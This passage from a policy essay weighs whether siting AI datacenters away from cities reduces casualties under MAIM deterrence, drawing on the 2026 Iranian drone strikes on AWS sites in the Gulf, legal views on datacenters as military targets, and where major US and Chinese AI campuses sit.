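| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |
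| All three hold | about 25% |

The last figure, the product of the other three, is one researcher's estimate of the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. It is not the chance of a missile strike, since cyberattacks alone could cause the delay. The same numbers imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China delays American AI and the United States does not back down. Remote placement would matter most in that case, if the conflict escalated to missile strikes.

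Supporters and critics have given the measure different weight. Arnold's AI Frontiers essay names rural datacenters as one of four main areas of MAIM, alongside communication and verification, sabotage techniques and mutual observation. The September reply by Hendrycks and Khoja leaves siting out of its list of MAIM's measures, which covers escalation ladders, links between AI disruption and national security interests, talks on red lines, restraint in hardening, and verification. They did not rely on siting when defending MAIM against the charge that it would lead to war, though the omission does not mean that they had dropped the idea.

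### A worked example

A simple formula shows how the possible effects of remote placement compare:

Expected deaths = p × (d + q × W)

Here p is the chance that a rival strikes the datacenter, d is the number of people the strike kills directly, q is the chance that the strike leads to a wider war, and W is the number of people that war would kill. All the numbers below are invented, with W set at 10 million.

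| Site | p | d | q | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 2% | 2,000 | 2% | 4,040 |
| Remote, same risk of wider war | 2% | 50 | 2% | 4,001 |
| Remote, half the risk of wider war | 2% | 50 | 1% | 2,001 |
| Remote, half the risk of wider war, strike twice as likely | 4% | 50 | 1% | 4,002 |

Moving the datacenter cuts direct deaths from 2,000 to 50, but this lowers total expected deaths by only 39, because nearly all of them come from the wider war. If the move also halves the chance of that war, total expected deaths fall by about half. But that gain disappears if a remote site makes a strike about twice as likely.

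The study by Burdette and Demelash gives some reason to worry about this, since it treats the downsides of an attack as one of the things leaders weigh. A strike that kills 50 people brings the attacker less condemnation, and probably less retaliation, than one that kills 2,000. Leaders may also be more willing to use force if they think they can avoid a general war, and an empty target area makes that seem more likely. A supporter of MAIM could answer that a threat that is easier to carry out is also easier to believe, so fewer states would start the projects that provoke strikes, and p would fall. There is no good evidence on which effect is larger.

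The result is much clearer when a wider war is very unlikely, for instance because the attacked country has little ability to fight back. With q at zero, the city site has 40 expected deaths and the remote site has one. The chance of a strike on the remote site would have to rise from 2 percent to 80 percent to cancel the benefit.

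## 2026: strikes on cloud datacenters and where AI sites are being built

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones hit two datacenters in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing provider, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Nobody had used physical force against public cloud infrastructure before, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia for the British defense institute RUSI.

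### The strikes in the Gulf

The drones that hit the UAE sites were Shahed 136s, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. These are cheap drones with small warheads, not the hypersonic missiles that Hendrycks and colleagues had worried about. Satellite images in SynMax's *Ground Truth* (2026) show a change to the roof of an AWS datacenter in the Khalifa Industrial Zone, which lies on the coast between Abu Dhabi and Dubai, tens of miles from the center of either. Bahrain's main island is only about 30 miles long, so no datacenter there can be far from the capital, Manama.

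AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Neither RUSI nor Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* mentions any deaths or injuries at the sites. Distance from cities may explain little of this, since datacenters employ few people for their size and the drones carried small warheads.

The harm to customers was much wider. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which have their own power and cooling so that the region can survive the loss of one. The strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE region at once. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and the ride and delivery app Careem reported disruptions, according to Tom's Hardware. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that on that Monday the outage left millions of UAE residents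 unable to pay for taxis, get meals delivered or check their bank balances.

Iran hit AWS in Bahrain again a few weeks later, and the last reported strike came in early April, according to Tom's Hardware. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* describes missile damage to two sites in the Bahraini towns of Zallaq and Askar. On April 30 Amazon said that restoring service would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on one of the UAE zones and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers with backups elsewhere could move, but those who had stored data only in the abandoned zone lost it.

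Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on Bahrain was meant to identify the role of such centers in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including the AI model Claude for certain intelligence tasks. But Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said classified government work stays in facilities on American soil. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings served any military. They suggest that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and make ordinary residents feel the war.

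AWS responded by urging customers to move their work out of the region. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that companies set on building in the Middle East might need missile defenses for their datacenters. By September the UAE was considering underground datacenters, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Other countries were considering smaller sites spread over more places, according to an article by Rina Chandran, summarized in *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*.

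### Distance and dependence

Moving the Khalifa datacenter a hundred miles into the desert would not have helped people whose banks ran on it. People who depend on a datacenter are safe from its loss only if another one can take over from a place the attacker will not also hit. AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of each other, according to Fortune (2026). That is far enough apart to keep one fire or flood from reaching every zone, but a country with hundreds of drones could still hit them all. The Minuteman's builders also spaced their silos, but they did so to keep one explosion from destroying two silos, not to stop an attacker who could aim at each of them.

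The strikes provide little evidence about whether MAIM works, because Iran made no demand about AI development and attacked cloud datacenters in a war that had already started. They leave open whether a threat of attack would persuade a state to give up a superintelligence project, and whether hitting an isolated datacenter in peacetime would start a war. They do show that a government will attack commercial datacenters when it sees some advantage in it, and that it can do so with little effort. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that an attacker can take a datacenter fully offline by knocking out some of its chillers, the machines that cool it.

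The strikes also raised the question of whether American datacenters are lawful military targets. The Intercept (2026) compares the growing network of datacenters to the "nuclear sponge" of rural missile silos and asks whether an $11 billion Amazon site in Indiana, whose 500,000 chips helped build Claude, is now the equivalent of a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, answered that it depends on what the site is doing at the time of the attack. Training a model that an army is using could make it a lawful target, but having trained one last year would not. Under the dominant legal view, the whole of a building that serves both soldiers and civilians can become a military objective, although an attacker still has to weigh the harm to civilians.

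Datacenters that work only for the military are an easier case, and several are near cities. The Intercept reports that Microsoft serves its two Pentagon-only cloud regions from Des Moines and Northern Virginia, and that Oracle runs Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. These locations fit poorly with the rule in Article 58 about keeping military objectives away from populated areas. These datacenters are also probably a better place to start than the largest AI campuses, because an enemy would have a reason to destroy them whatever it believed about superintelligence.

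### Defend, strike or disperse

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in June, called datacenters "key terrain" that commanders must plan to defend. They expect a few dozen very large campuses to hold so much economic and military value that sabotage, cyberattacks and missile strikes become serious possibilities. Sites deep inside the United States or China have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. A campus in a desert would be easier to defend than one in a suburb, where falling debris could land on houses. But the defenses would break the agreement against hardening that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

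Vogt and Kollars also give two examples in which building away from the capital creates a new problem. Taiwan is putting AI datacenters in the south, far from crowded Taipei. Most analysts expect a Chinese invasion to aim for the major ports or the area around Taipei, but valuable datacenters in the south could give China another reason to land there. In Finland, datacenter construction is spreading north toward Lapland, which borders Russia, and Vogt and Kollars think Russia may find new ways to threaten sites in the far north.

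In August, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered datacenters from the attacker's side. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that American officials run a scenario exercise on when and how they might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Stokes has in mind a surprise breakthrough that puts China close to AGI first. The options range from diplomacy through espionage and cyberattack to bombing, and Stokes wants officials to work out beforehand which facilities they would hit, with what weapons, and what intelligence would justify it. Futurism quotes Stokes as writing that conventional bombs could work, but that using them "would cross a major threshold" in relations between Washington and Beijing.

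William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a nonprofit in Washington, said that striking datacenters over what they might do in the future would be the height of recklessness, and warned of a shooting war between nuclear powers. Stokes recommended a study rather than a strike, and also acknowledged the risk of general war. The CNAS report itself gives reasons for caution. AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because it would still have to be turned into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and its arrival may be too gradual for anyone to observe.

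Stokes describes a leading country considering an attack on a rival that is about to overtake it. This is closer to the case that worried Burdette and Demelash than to the one MAIM mostly covers. The possibility of such an attack gives China good reason to keep its datacenters away from its cities, though American planners might also find it easier to justify bombing remote sites.

Researchers at RAND would rather make an attack pointless. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr wants each country to hide, disperse, harden and defend its own AI program, and to promise formally not to attack the other's. He thinks peace in the Cold War depended on each side knowing that it could not get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM keeps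 both sides permanently ready to make one. Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War, and would add preparations against new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win or slow it.

Remote placement is hard to combine with dispersal. A country that replaces one giant campus with fifty smaller ones needs fifty grid connections, and many of the available ones will be near towns. A rival would have less reason to strike any one of the fifty, because its loss would matter less, but a strike might kill more people. Hiding the datacenters causes another problem, because a rival that cannot find them cannot check that they are away from cities or that they are doing what their owner claims.

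Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists reinforced buildings, underground construction, drone jamming and air defense as costly hardening measures that may still fail against a long campaign of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

### Where the largest sites are

Developers plan to build 67 percent of new American datacenters in rural areas, where energy is cheaper, according to Vogt and Kollars. This seems to match the siting advice by coincidence, but the locations of the largest AI campuses are more mixed. The table gives the power that their owners had planned or announced by the end of 2025, with approximate distances and city populations from the 2020 census.

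| Site | Power | Nearest sizable city | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus, Tennessee | More than 1 GW | Memphis (633,000) | In the city |
| OpenAI's Stargate campus, Texas | 1.2 GW | Abilene (125,000) | On the city's edge |
| Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana | 2.2 GW | South Bend (103,000) | 15 miles |
| Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | 2 GW, possibly rising to 5 GW | Monroe (48,000) | 30 miles |

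A gigawatt (GW) is enough to power a city. The Indiana and Louisiana sites are far enough from South Bend and Monroe that an accurate conventional missile would do almost no direct damage to either city. However, New Carlisle, a town of about 1,900 people, is beside Amazon's Indiana campus. The Memphis site clearly fails the test. Abilene is harder to judge, because an accurate missile might harm few residents but a stray one could land in a neighborhood.

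China had built or announced more than 250 AI datacenters by mid-2024, in every region, according to Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). A government program steers computing from the crowded east toward the interior, where land and power are cheaper. One of the program's main clusters is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, about 25 miles from the center of Hohhot, a municipality of 3.4 million people. The cluster's power is hard to compare with that of the American sites because China sets its targets in computing speed rather than electricity. Horinger is far from Beijing and Shanghai, but it is slightly closer to Hohhot than Meta's campus is to Monroe, a much smaller city.

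Some sites that look suitably remote are next to something worse than a city:

- **Cheyenne, Wyoming.** In 2025 the companies Crusoe and Tallgrass announced a campus near the city that could grow to 10 gigawatts. F.E. Warren Air Force Base, at the edge of Cheyenne, commands the Minuteman missiles in Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado, so American officials could mistake an attack on the campus for one on their nuclear forces.
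- **Amarillo, Texas.** Fermi America plans an 11-gigawatt campus beside Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear warheads. The company also wants to build reactors there.
- **Berwick, Pennsylvania.** Amazon has a campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant. A missile that missed could hit the plant, and an attacker might choose the plant deliberately to cut the datacenter's power.

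A 7.2-gigawatt campus planned for 13,000 acres in Montana may belong with these. Malmstrom's missile field covers much of central Montana, but Vogt and Kollars don't say where in the state the campus would be. They also describe a proposal for 40,000 acres of rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. Of the American plans they list, this one comes closest to what the siting argument would recommend if it also covered power plants, because an attack on the station would not necessarily black out a city.

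### What decides location

Power is usually the main constraint on a large AI datacenter, which needs a reliable supply, often on the scale of gigawatts. Connecting to the grid can take years in some parts of the United States, according to Brookings. Permits, environmental reviews and shortages of equipment and skilled labor add to the delay. Many developers therefore build their own power plants on site, which avoids the wait for a grid connection and happens to separate the datacenter's electricity from the public's.

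Where a datacenter can go also depends on the work it does. Answering users' questions is sensitive to delay, so companies have reason to do it near their customers, often near cities. They can train models almost anywhere, which suits the siting proposal because a rival worried about superintelligence would care most about training and AI research. But Brookings notes that frontier development also includes running models for research.

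Local opposition now also limits where datacenters can be built. According to Brookings, some counties already have moratoriums on new datacenters, and bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in some states with bipartisan support. Opponents complain about electricity and water use, local power prices, the effect on land and how few jobs the sites create. Brookings does not list the danger of becoming a military target among these complaints, but it would give rural residents another reason to object.

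Supporters have tried to answer the opposition by appealing to national security. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued in May that datacenters are critical because they will connect the Pentagon's aircraft, missiles and drones, as Fortune (2026) reports. If Deptula is right, datacenters are also more likely to be lawful targets, which gives the people living beside them more reason to worry.

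Local opposition to datacenters in the United States may push some construction abroad, including to Gulf states within range of Iranian drones. Brookings asks whether American constraints will send a meaningful share of AI infrastructure overseas. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and ample capital, and the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States.

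None of these pressures has much to do with protecting civilians from strikes. Companies that build far from cities do so mostly for cheap land and electricity, and they could return to the suburbs if cheap land and electricity became easier to get there.

### Whether rivals are acting as MAIM predicts

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Humans still direct the work, so this is not yet a full intelligence recursion, but it is close enough that MAIM implies there should be threats, demands for inspection and perhaps some sabotage. Little of this has been visible publicly between the United States and China. According to CNAS, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

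Mazarr's explanation is that neither government thinks the way MAIM predicts. American officials assume they are ahead and will stay ahead. Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and they do not expect a sudden defeat. This explanation is plausible, but good covert sabotage would look like a training run that went badly, so the lack of news reports doesn't prove that nobody has tried it.

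Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests a different way of handling automated research, called "pacing", which would be prepared now in case it becomes necessary. The government would set thresholds for when automated research becomes dangerous, and companies that crossed one would have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The proposal also warns that a political backlash could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new datacenters.

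Under pacing, a government slows the riskiest research at its own companies, so nobody has to threaten a datacenter. Pacing could also make a rival less afraid of a sudden leap, and so less likely to consider a strike. But an American policy would not bind Chinese laboratories. Chinese officials would also have to trust the American government's claim that its companies had slowed down, unless the two governments agreed to share evidence through the channel that Trump and Xi asked for in May.
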